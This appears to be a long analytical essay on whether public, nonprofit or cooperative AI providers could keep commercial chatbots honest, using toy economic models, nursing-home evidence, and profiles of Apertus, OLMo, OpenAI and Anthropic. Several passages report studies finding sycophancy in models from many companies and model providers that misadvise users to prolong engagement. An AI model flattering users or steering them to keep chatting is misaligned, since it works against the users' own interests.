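The usual objection to political chatbots is that conservatives and liberals will each choose the one that shares their politics and hear what they already believe. Hall raises this objection in Harrison's article, but he also sees an advantage in having a choice of models, because no single company then dictates values to everyone. *AI's Political Architecture*, by one of the slant study's three authors, says that rival political models could produce either healthy competition or a media system that billionaires control.

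The theory partly answers this objection, because it doesn't require anyone to listen to both sides. The two drug makers gave honest advice because the doctor could leave, and they would have had the same reason to if she had used only one of their models for her whole career. Similarly, a conservative who only uses a conservative chatbot is protected as long as its maker knows she would switch if another chatbot served her better.

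The reply fails if she would never consider the other side's chatbot. The left's provider would still be willing to expose the right's errors, but she wouldn't learn of them because she wouldn't use its product. The guarantee allows for reluctance to switch. If she would need an improvement of 0.2 before she used the other side's chatbot, her own side's chatbot can leave her up to 0.2 worse off without losing her. When users choose chatbots by political side, they therefore weaken competition on politics, the one area where these products oppose each other.

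People tend to choose the chatbot that matches their politics, but not always. In one of He and colleagues' two experiments, 293 Americans chose between the left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checkers after seeing examples of the outlets each one used. Among liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4 percent of moderates. Among conservatives, 64.2 percent chose the right-leaning one and the rest chose the left-leaning one.

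X users can ask Grok or Perplexity to check a post. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) analysed 1.67 million such requests from February to September 2025. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. But both chatbots were more likely to rate Republicans' posts as inaccurate, and Republicans themselves more often asked for checks on posts by Republicans, so Grok's users didn't necessarily get the answers they wanted. When both chatbots rated the same post, they gave the same verdict 52.6 percent of the time, and one called it true and the other false 13.6 percent of the time, so someone who asks both will fairly often learn that one of them must be wrong.

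There is also some demand for balance. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's views, and they trusted the models more when the models were given a simple instruction to be neutral. That gives mainstream companies a commercial reason to reduce their models' slant, and doing so may help most users more than a new partisan chatbot would.

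Being able to leave a chatbot only helps users who can recognise bad advice, and the evidence that they can is less encouraging. In He and colleagues' other experiment, participants used both chatbots. Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines by 0.93 points on a five-point scale and lowered trust in false ones by 0.78, and it made little difference whether the chatbot shared the participant's politics. But trust fell by 0.96 when a chatbot called a true headline false, and rose by 0.45 when it called a false one true. The right-leaning chatbot made slightly more mistakes, so the conservatives who chose it got slightly less accurate verdicts, probably without knowing.

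Partisans who would never switch providers can still benefit from moderates who would. If a provider offers everyone the same model, it may have to keep that model honest to retain its moderate customers, so its most loyal customers get an honest model too. Once the provider can recognise each user's politics and adapt its answers, it can be honest with only the moderates.

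## What would a public or nonprofit provider have to be like to help?

Companies whose chatbots disagree about politics can still share a commercial interest in their users' time, data and subscription renewals. A government, a charity or a user-owned cooperative could run a provider that doesn't depend on those things, which might give users an alternative without the same bias. But none of these owners is automatically free of that bias, and being free of it isn't enough to protect users.

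### Which interests would help

The market alignment condition shows what a newcomer would have to want. Let s be the existing providers' shared bias, measured as before relative to the user's own utility. If the newcomer's bias is −r times s, where r is zero or more, the shared bias cancels with these weights:

r/(1 + r) on the existing providers, and 1/(1 + r) on the newcomer

An honest newcomer wants exactly what the user wants, so its r is zero. A newcomer with an opposite bias of any size will also help, because the weights adjust to it.

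The newcomer can help without caring about the user. In the earlier example of another hour online, 30 percent of hours are good for her, and each usual provider gets 0.4 times her utility, plus 0.6 whenever she continues. Suppose a campaign group that wants only to get people offline launches a chatbot, and the group gets 1 when she stops and 0 when she continues. Her utility then equals 2.5 times a usual provider's utility plus 1.5 times the group's, minus 1.5. The group would like her to stop every time, but in the equilibrium that is worst for her, she stops in only 40 percent of hours. If the group deployed an honest model, she would use it and stop in 70 percent.

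A newcomer with a weaker version of the shared bias can also protect the user, as long as it puts a weight of less than ½ on her continuing. A partly state-owned company might qualify. Poyago-Theotoky explains in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises* that economists often assume such a company pursues a weighted average of social welfare and its own profit. If the company's profit came from users' hours, welfare would need more than half the weight.

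### The cost of a weaker model

A public or nonprofit provider will probably have less money than its rivals, and therefore a weaker model. Suppose it is honest but right only 80 percent of the time, in good hours and bad. A user who follows its advice gets 0.8, compared with 0.7 on her own.

The usual providers know which hours are good. To keep her, they need only match the newcomer, or barely beat it. They can do this by telling her to continue in every good hour and in 2/7 of the bad ones, which makes her right 0.3 + 0.7 × 5/7 = 80 percent of the time. Without the newcomer, they could have misadvised her in 3/7 of the bad hours, leaving her right only 70 percent of the time. She therefore gains 0.1, but still gets 0.8 rather than 1, even though the model she uses could have advised her correctly every time. This is consistent with the theorem, because its benchmark includes only information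 that all the providers in the mix share.

In this example, each percentage point of accuracy above 70 is worth a point to the user. A model that is right 70 percent of the time or less adds nothing, because she does at least as well by always stopping. If she is reluctant to switch and moves only for an improvement of more than 0.1, the usual providers can leave her with 0.7, just as they could without the 80 percent model.

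The next table shows the least she can get in equilibrium when different newcomers join several usual providers and she switches freely.

| Newcomer | Fully informed | Right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0.8 |
| Opposed (0.4 × her utility, plus 0.6 if she stops) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Campaign group (1 if she stops) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Mildly biased (0.6 × her utility, plus 0.4 if she continues) | 1 | 0.7 |
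| Same bias as the others | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The mildly biased provider helps only if its model is accurate enough. It would get 0.63 by offering an honest model that was right 80 percent of the time, but it gets 0.66 by leaving her with the usual providers' misleading advice, which at least never makes her miss a good hour. It would have a reason to step in only if its model were right more than 86 percent of the time.

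A user could also ask both the honest model and a biased, fully informed one. If the biased model can't predict the honest one's answer, the advice that best serves its provider leaves her right 92.5 percent of the time. But if the provider can look up the honest answer first, it can mislead her as much as that answer allows, and she is again right only 80 percent of the time. Looking it up would be easy if the honest model were open to everyone.

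### A provider with no customers

Once the usual providers have matched the public or nonprofit provider's honest model, users have no reason to leave them. The new provider protects users because they could switch to it, so it may be helping even if hardly anyone uses it.

A commercial company couldn't do this job for long. With no customers, it would have no income, and when it closed, its rivals could go back to giving worse advice. An organisation funded by taxes, donations or an endowment could stay in the market. This is a strong argument for public or charitable funding, even if public bodies have no better motives than companies. But the funders would have to keep paying for a service with few users, which many politicians and donors would see as a failure.

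The provider must also be able to serve the people who switch. Hansmann (1996), in *The Changing Roles of Public, Private, and Nonprofit Enterprise*, found that nonprofits expand slowly when demand rises, probably in part because they can't raise money by selling shares. He thought governments could expand a service faster. An AI provider would need access to enough computing power to handle a sudden influx of users.

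Finally, users must prefer the honest model when they try it. A frank public chatbot would lose a user who prefers flattery after a quarrel with her sister, and its rivals would have no reason to become franker. So a public provider is likely to do more to reduce errors that users eventually notice than to reduce flattery.

### Why buyers might trust a nonprofit

A nonprofit may earn a surplus, but it can't pay that surplus to the people who control it. Hansmann's theory of *contract failure* is that this rule protects buyers who can't judge what they are getting. For example, a donor who pays to feed people abroad can't check whether the food arrived, so she has more reason to trust an organisation whose managers can't pocket what they save by sending less.

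The argument is weaker for nonprofits that sell services to the people who use them. Hansmann found little evidence that they offer better quality than companies charging similar prices. He thought many were left over from a time when they depended on donations, or survived because of tax breaks. Perhaps the only clear case of customers needing the protection of a nonprofit was early nineteenth-century savings banks, whose depositors could do little to check what a banker did with their money.

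Later writers doubt the theory further. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) argues that buyers now have much better information, and that an organisation's purpose better explains why it becomes a nonprofit. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than companies.

The ban on paying out profits removes the owners' interest in money but not the managers' interest in growth, and Hansmann thought nonprofit managers were often inclined to build empires. A nonprofit that measures its success by the hours people spend with its chatbot has the same bias as its commercial rivals.

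### Public firms among private ones

Economists call a market in which public and private firms compete a *mixed oligopoly*. In *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly*, De Fraja and Delbono (1989) found that a public firm trying to maximise social welfare should act as if it were maximising profit when it has enough private rivals.

Suppose a product's price is 10 minus the total amount firms produce, and producing an amount q costs each firm q²/2. The model then gives the following welfare (buyers' gains plus firms' profits).

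| Private rivals | Public firm pursues welfare | Public firm pursues profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0 | 31.3 |
| 2 | 36.1 | 36.0 |
| 3 | 38.8 | 38.9 |
| 10 | 45.4 | 45.6 |

A public firm that pursues welfare keeps producing until its last unit costs as much to make as buyers will pay for it, so it makes twice as much as each rival. This lowers the price, but the rivals could have made its last few units more cheaply. With three or more rivals, the price is already low enough that this extra production cost outweighs the benefit of lowering the price further.

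This result doesn't apply when providers share a bias. More rivals lower prices, but a hundred biased providers can leave a user with the same 0.7 as one. An honest newcomer is therefore as valuable to her when there are many biased providers as when there are few.

A second version of the model better fits the case of a weak AI provider. Suppose a private firm produces at no cost and a public firm spends 2 per unit. On its own, the private firm would charge 5 and earn 25. If the public firm enters and pursues welfare, the price falls to 2, the private firm earns 4 and the public firm breaks even. The public firm's costs limit how much its rival can charge, just as the honest model's accuracy limits how badly its rivals can advise the user. Capuano and De Feo (2008) found that keeping an inefficient firm public can be better for welfare than privatising it, even if privatisation would make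 it much more efficient.

Public firms can also drive private ones out. Poyago-Theotoky shows that if all firms have the same constant cost per unit, the public firm sells at cost and its private rivals produce nothing. Even inefficient nonprofits can do this. In Hansmann's example, two hospitals each have $100 million in assets. The investor-owned one earns 7.5 percent after tax, just enough to satisfy its investors. The nonprofit earns only 3 percent, but it has no investors to satisfy, so it can put the money into new buildings every year and eventually take all of its rival's patients.

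Large AI companies could probably keep their users by matching a weak public model. A start-up that hoped to sell honest advice would be more vulnerable, because it would have to compete with a free service. If that kept the start-up out of the market, and its model would have been better than the public one, users could be worse off.

### The case for a public option

The law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott made a broader case for such services in their 2019 book *The Public Option*. The Roosevelt Institute (2026) quotes their definition of a public option as a government programme that provides an important service at a reasonable cost and coexists with private alternatives. According to a critical review in Economics21, two of their criteria for when a public option is likely to work better than vouchers are that access to the service is fundamental to equality or liberty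 and that the market works badly.

They also distinguish "competitive" from "baseline" public options, as a review in Jotwell notes. A competitive option is a full alternative to private services, while a baseline option guarantees a minimum that people can add to. An honest model that is right 80 percent of the time works like a baseline option, except that it also improves what other providers offer.

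Sitaraman and Alstott don't recommend public options for everything. When Robert Kuttner of *The American Prospect* asked them about a public competitor to Facebook, they doubted the service was important enough to justify one. They also warned that any limits a public competitor set on speech would raise First Amendment questions. An American government chatbot would face a similar problem whenever officials decided what it should refuse to discuss.

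### Evidence from hospitals and nursing homes

In 1992, nonprofits had 64 percent of American short-term hospital beds, governments 24 percent and for-profit companies 12 percent. Hansmann reports that researchers had found no clear evidence that nonprofit hospitals gave better care, or significantly more free care to the uninsured. He suggests that patients didn't need the protection of nonprofit ownership, because their doctors could judge hospitals for them.

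Nursing homes are a better test, since frail residents often can't judge the care or easily leave. Between 1971 and 1985, while the industry nearly doubled, the nonprofits' share grew from 18 to 23 percent. Hansmann took this as some evidence that a minority of customers trusted nonprofits more, although subsidies and favourable regulators may also have helped. A later study by David Grabowski and colleagues found that nonprofit homes gave short-stay patients better care. The difference was consistent only after the researchers corrected for differences between the homes' patients, according to a summary in Healthcare Economist's *Effect of nursing home ownership on quality* (2013).

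Comparing the two kinds of home can miss the effect that matters most here, which is the effect of nonprofits on their competitors. In the example with the 80 percent model, the biased providers end up giving advice exactly as good as the honest one's, so a researcher who compared them would find no difference and might conclude that the honest provider was useless. It would be better to compare markets with many nonprofits to markets with few.

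Grabowski and Hirth (2003), in *Competitive spillovers across nonprofit and profit nursing homes*, found that a larger nonprofit share among American nursing homes improved quality in the for-profit homes and in the market overall. This is the closest evidence that an honest minority can improve its rivals, though it may work differently than in the AI theory. Grabowski and Hirth suggest that nonprofit status signals quality to customers who can't judge it themselves.

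German evidence is less encouraging. In *Entry decisions and asymmetric competition between non-profit and for-profit homes*, Grant, Kesternich and Van Biesebroeck (2019) found that nursing homes compete much more strongly with others of the same type than with the other type. If customers see a nonprofit as a different product, a for-profit home has less reason to match it. A public chatbot known as a worthy service for schools and libraries might likewise put little pressure on commercial chatbots.

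For-profit providers can also influence nonprofit ones. American nonprofit nursing homes are less likely than for-profit ones to put patients in Medicare's highest-paying billing categories, but both types use those categories more where for-profit homes dominate the market.

### Whom the provider answers to

A provider's legal form matters less than who can replace its managers or cut off its money.

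| Owner | Answers to | Why it might lack the shared bias | What it might want instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Voters | Extra use costs money and earns none | Good publicity for the party in power |
| Nonprofit funded by gifts | Donors | It doesn't need users' money | Progress for the donors' causes |
| Nonprofit funded by fees | Mostly its own board | It has no shareholders | Growth |
| Cooperative | Members who use it | Members live with the results | Whatever members like at the time |

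A government that pays for each reply has a reason to keep conversations short, whereas commercial providers usually have a reason to prolong them. But a government isn't politically neutral, and Poyago-Theotoky notes that governments can use a public firm's official objective to disguise their real aims. A user who relied on a state chatbot for everything might avoid the commercial bias but be exposed to a political one. She would be safer using it for questions about her health or how she spends her time, and choosing among commercial rivals with opposed politics for questions about how to vote.

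Companies can also use politics to weaken a public rival. Kuttner gives the example of the US Postal Service, whose private competitors persuaded Congress to limit its ability to innovate. Sitaraman and Alstott reply that companies lobby against every kind of policy, and that simple, familiar programmes such as Social Security are hard to cut because people use and defend them. An AI provider that protects people mainly by offering them an alternative may not have such defenders, because few people would know they had benefited.

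A chatbot funded by donors doesn't need paying customers, but the donors don't experience its advice. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* distinguishes nonprofits that serve donors from those that serve their customers, and argues that contract failure applies only to the first kind. A donor who wants people to spend less time online would help users in the example, even if that were her only goal, but a donor with a large stake in AI companies might not. Donors who can't judge the advice may judge the charity by its number of users, which brings back the bias their money was supposed to remove.

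Nonprofits funded by fees are the most likely to imitate their rivals, because they also depend on renewals. Their directors usually choose their own successors, so outsiders can't easily correct them. Hansmann found a different failing in nonprofit nursing homes, which tended to serve the expensive end of the market and whose managers preferred to offer no care rather than low-quality care. An AI nonprofit with similar standards might offer excellent advice to people who can afford it and leave everyone else with the usual providers.

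Cooperatives come closest to giving users what they want, since the members who elect the managers also use the product. Hansmann found that cooperatives mostly succeed with simple, uniform goods, because members of one that sells something complex find it hard to agree on decisions and often make poor ones. Advice from an AI model is very complex. A cooperative of people with similar needs, such as family doctors who want to know which patients need no drug, would have less to argue about. Its members could also vote for frank answers at an annual meeting, when they are not upset and looking for reassurance.

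## Do existing public, nonprofit and cooperative AI providers meet that test?

A public, nonprofit or cooperative provider can protect users from a bias that commercial providers share only if it has different interests, a service that ordinary people can use, and a model good enough to be worth switching to. No existing project clearly has all three. Several don't offer the public a model, and the models that public and nonprofit bodies have trained themselves are well behind the best.

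### Switzerland's public model

Apertus probably comes closest to meeting the test. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the national supercomputing centre in Lugano and released it in September 2025. The Swiss AI Initiative, which runs the project, publishes the training data, code and methods as well as the weights. It also tries to leave out personal information and material whose owners have opted out of AI training.

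Public money pays for most of this work, so the developers earn nothing when someone chats with Apertus for longer. Their motive is largely national independence. In Blick's *Apertus 2.0*, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's two leaders, argues that Switzerland can't count on access to foreign AI. The article gives the example of Anthropic blocking Claude in June 2026 because of American export controls. A government worried about losing access to AI has no obvious reason to want its citizens to spend more time using it.

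Apertus's developers want people's conversations because they lack the everyday feedback that large companies have. Since September 2026, Proton has let people choose Apertus in its chatbot Lumo, and it passes their anonymised chats to the researchers if they explicitly agree. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) also describes this feedback as voluntary. By contrast, the six American companies that King and colleagues studied appeared to train on consumers' chats by default.

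Waiting for consent may slow Apertus down. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead by training directly on users' feedback. If that happens, a provider that respects its users' privacy will find it harder to offer them a competitive model.

Ordinary people can use Apertus through Proton's Lumo and more than ten other services, including some from the telecoms company Swisscom. Proton's interests are mixed, since its main shareholder is a nonprofit foundation but it earns its money from subscriptions. Nobody has published a figure for how many people use Apertus. According to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, people have downloaded it more than four million times, but the project knows of only about 70 outside organisations or products that use it. The canton of Ticino is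 adopting it to translate administrative documents.

Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus user community, told Swissinfo that the model is a foundation for companies and researchers to adapt. He said it was never intended as a rival to ChatGPT, although Allen's *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative* (2025) presented it as one.

An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that works with Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. In the project's own tests, the largest original model scored well below open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, is better at reasoning and can interpret images.

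The digital agency Liip tried Apertus in a service that answers questions about the city of Zurich. Version 1.5 was more likely than its predecessor to respond that it lacked information, but it still kept to its sources less reliably than commercial models did. Liip hasn't used Apertus for clients. The service got Zurich's population wrong partly because its search software hadn't found the latest figure. A public provider would therefore have to build both the model and good software around it.

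Apertus may at least make different mistakes than its rivals, because about 40 percent of its training data is in languages other than English, compared with an estimated 10 percent for other current models. But its openness limits its training data, because the developers can't use data that they would have to keep secret or don't have permission to use. They are already training version 2.0, which they plan to release in 2027. Schlag says it will be the largest model they can train on their own computers.

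### Other projects

The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, a nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, makes the OLMo models. Like the Swiss developers, it publishes its training data and code. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia together promised it $152 million for open models for science. The institute doesn't need income from chats, although Nvidia benefits when people use more AI. Anyone can try OLMo on the institute's website, but the site is more a demonstration than an everyday product. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (December 2025) judged that no American open-weight model released that year, including the institute's, was as good as the top Chinese ones.

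Public AI is a nonprofit that runs a chatbot website but doesn't train models. The site opened in September 2025 with Apertus and a model from Singapore's national AI programme, and it ran on donated computing time. The organisation said at the time that advertising subsidies also helped pay for the free service, and that it hoped governments and other institutions would support it in the long run. If advertising became its main income, it would have the same reason as a commercial provider to keep people chatting.

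OpenEuroLLM is a group of 20 European universities, companies and supercomputing centres that is building open models for all the EU's official languages. It has €37.4 million for the three years from February 2025, of which €20.6 million comes from an EU programme. By comparison, Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025, according to a report that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenEuroLLM wants businesses and public bodies to adapt its models, so ordinary users will depend on someone else to turn the models into a chatbot.

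Two other well-known projects aim to help people who build AI. CalCompute would be a public computing cluster in California. A September 2025 state law created a group to plan it and asked for a report by 1 January 2027, but the work depends on funding from the legislature. Current AI is an international fund that began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with pledges of $400 million. It gives grants for AI in the public interest, and its backers include Google, whose chatbot might compete with a successful grantee's product.

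Cooperatives already run some specialised AI and data services, but no major general-purpose chatbot belongs to its users. READ-COOP, an Innsbruck cooperative owned by archives, universities and individuals, runs Transkribus, which transcribes historical handwriting. In Switzerland, members of the cooperative MIDATA decide which research projects may use their health data. Both cooperatives have a narrow purpose that members can easily agree on, as Hansmann's findings about cooperatives would predict.

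| Project | Does it gain from users' time or data? | Can ordinary users choose it? | How good is its model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Not from time, and from data only with consent | Yes, through Lumo and other services | About two years behind at launch |
| OLMo | Not directly | Yes, on the institute's website | Behind the best Chinese open-weight models in 2025 |
| Public AI | Possibly, through advertising | Yes | As good as the models it hosts |
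| OpenEuroLLM | No | Not directly | The project runs until early 2028 |
| CalCompute | No | No | Has no model |
| Current AI | No | No | Has no model |
| READ-COOP | Charges for the pages it processes | Yes, for reading handwriting | Not comparable |

### How much does it matter to be behind?

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are much closer to the leaders than Apertus is. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

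Other estimates are slightly larger. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests with published questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This may be because some models' training data included published questions.

These figures don't show how much better a closed model's advice is. A provider that is two years behind can still give users a good alternative on questions that every good model has answered correctly for years, but even a three-month gap leaves them without one on questions that only the newest models can answer. A provider that stays a fixed time behind therefore protects users on most tasks that commercial models could already do that long ago, as long as its interests differ from those of commercial providers.

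Some of the biases that AI companies share concern fairly easy questions. A model doesn't need advanced mathematical ability to tell someone that she was partly to blame for a quarrel or has spent long enough online. The research firm RedMonk thinks open-weight models became "good enough" for practical work between April and July 2026, depending on the standard, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. But users often choose one chatbot for everything, so a public model that gives frank personal advice may lose them if it can't also fix their spreadsheets.

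### Serving a company's model through a public body

A government or charity could avoid most of the gap by running a commercial open-weight model itself. Suppose a public library ran Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own computers for its members. Moonshot wouldn't see their conversations or earn money from their time. The library could delete the chats, instruct the model to be frank and brief, and keep using a version that worked well instead of replacing it whenever a new one came out.

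The library would still be using a model trained by Moonshot, which may have the sycophancy that Conlon and Schwardmann found in models from all eight companies they tested. Political restrictions can also remain when a model moves to a new host. Perplexity reduced them in DeepSeek's R1 by retraining it, and a public body with enough expertise could try to reduce flattery the same way. However, it would first have to find the biases by testing the model, because companies rarely disclose the data that caused them. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, which counted 16 notable open-weight releases. None came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

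The library's interests would differ from Moonshot's, but it can offer only the answers it can get from the model. If it wants to be honest but can't remove the model's flattery, its users get privacy and no advertising, but not franker advice.

Running these models is also expensive. Kimi K3, an earlier version, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored about 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on one chip about 23 points below. A small charity would probably have to rent computing power or accept a much weaker model than Raschka's figures suggest.

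It would also depend on companies' willingness to keep publishing their weights. RedMonk notes that Meta moved from its open Llama models to a closed one called Muse Spark, that Moonshot tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and K3, and that Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest recent Qwen model. Companies now usually wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights. A host can keep any model it has already downloaded, but if new releases stopped and closed models kept improving, a three-month lag behind them would grow to 15 months after a year.

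Public bodies in the United States also face possible restrictions on Chinese models. In July 2026, the White House raised the possibility of banning American companies from using them. More than 200 companies soon signed a letter against restricting open models, but a public agency would still have to consider the risk of a ban when choosing its supplier. If it used Ergo instead, its model would come from Amazon, which has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

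### How OpenAI's nonprofit became a shareholder

Two of the leading AI companies were meant to differ from ordinary businesses from the start. Their models are among the best and reach huge numbers of people, so they could do more for users than any of the public projects if their missions really changed their interests.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders said it was free from the need to make money. By 2019 it needed far more computing power than donors would pay for, so it set up a subsidiary that could take investment but limited investors' profits, at first to 100 times what they had put in. The nonprofit's board kept legal control. When the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board couldn't use its legal power to replace him without risking the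 company.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which its nonprofit would give up control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and removed the limits on investors' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint the company's board. The attorneys general also secured a commitment that the foundation's safety committee could stop a model's release.

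OpenAI argued that it couldn't pursue its mission without ordinary investment, and that the new structure would make the foundation one of the best-funded charities in history. Critics replied that the public had lost its claim to profits above the old limits. They also doubted that the foundation would restrain the company, because almost the same people sat on both boards.

The shares give the foundation a reason to want OpenAI to earn more from its users. For each dollar the company gained in value after the change, the foundation gained about 26 cents to spend on its causes. A charity that cared only about curing diseases might therefore welcome a more addictive chatbot if it made the company more valuable.

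OpenAI may soon face more pressure from investors. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed preliminary papers in June 2026 for a stock-market listing, although Altman said in September that it had delayed the plan. In November, he called the rivalry between developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it was a bad thing.

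### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public in November, describes its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The company must weigh this purpose, and the interests of people its conduct affects, against its shareholders' financial interests.

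The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, can appoint four of the company's seven directors. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it can replace the directors who make up most of the board. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors would still have to follow the rules about the company's public purpose even if the trust's special shares passed to someone with other aims.

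Anthropic argues that this structure lets it turn down profitable opportunities. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who contrasts Anthropic with Twitter. When Elon Musk offered far more than Twitter was worth, its directors had to put shareholders' money first, whatever they thought of him as an owner. A public benefit corporation's directors can consider more than the price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic warned investors its structure might lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests.

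Anthropic has also made decisions that probably cost it money. In April 2026, it restricted access to its Mythos model because the model was so good at finding security flaws, and it waited until June to offer the general public a comparable model with more safeguards. Gadinis told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders helped make this delay possible, but that Anthropic believed it was ahead of its rivals at the time. The company might find a delay much harder to accept if it were behind them.

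Critics doubt that the trust could win a serious dispute. Anthropic's seven founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita describes a case in which the trustees want a few more months of safety tests, and the founders and employees together neutralise them. After the listing, each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion, and employees' shares were worth an estimated $232 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but, like the OpenAI Foundation, they will have more to give if their company earns more.

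Outsiders also can't check all of the trust's powers, because the agreement governing it isn't public (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, objects that the founders' control leaves shareholders unable to hold the company to account (quoted in HeadTopics, *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*). Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, requires a public benefit corporation to report on its purpose only every other year, and only to its shareholders. Shareholders can sue if they think the company has struck the wrong balance, but users can't.

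Most of this debate concerns catastrophic risks, and a company could take those seriously while still flattering its users. The law requires Anthropic's directors to balance different interests but doesn't specify how much weight each should get. In the earlier example of another hour online, a provider that puts slightly more weight on the user's interests than on her continued use would want her to stop when the hour is bad for her. A leading company that met this standard would protect her better than an honest public provider with a much weaker model.

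It is unclear whether Anthropic meets the test. The company refuses advertisements, but it trains on consumers' chats by default, and its models showed the same kind of sycophancy as its rivals' models. OpenAI has the same legal form and decided to accept advertising, so legal form alone doesn't determine how a company treats its users.

### Have any of them changed a rival's conduct?

Nobody appears to have shown that a public, nonprofit or cooperative AI project has made a commercial company's products less addictive, more honest or more careful with users' data. In July 2025, Proton launched its chatbot Lumo with a promise never to train on users' chats. A month later, Anthropic announced that it would start training on its own users' chats by default. Lumo evidently didn't prevent that change, though one example proves little.

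An effect could exist without anyone having noticed it. Researchers studied nursing homes by comparing markets with many and few nonprofits, but this is harder to do with chatbots because companies offer much the same models in Switzerland as in countries without a public alternative. The projects are also so small, and their models so far behind, that large companies have had little reason to respond.

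Commercial open-weight models have visibly affected prices. The cost of running a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) in three years. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that Mozilla attributes much of the fall to Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek, which forced other companies to respond. Mozilla campaigns for open models and may give them too much credit, since better chips and software also lowered costs. But customers can easily compare prices, so companies had to respond to cheaper models in a way that they don't when a rival is only more candid.

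Anthropic may have influenced its competitors' safety policies. In September 2023, it published a policy that required stronger precautions as its models' abilities became more dangerous, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within the next eight months. They were not responding only to Anthropic's example, because the British government had asked leading companies for such policies before its AI summit that November. Anthropic did not have the same influence on OpenAI's advertising policy. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the same month that Anthropic refused to carry them.
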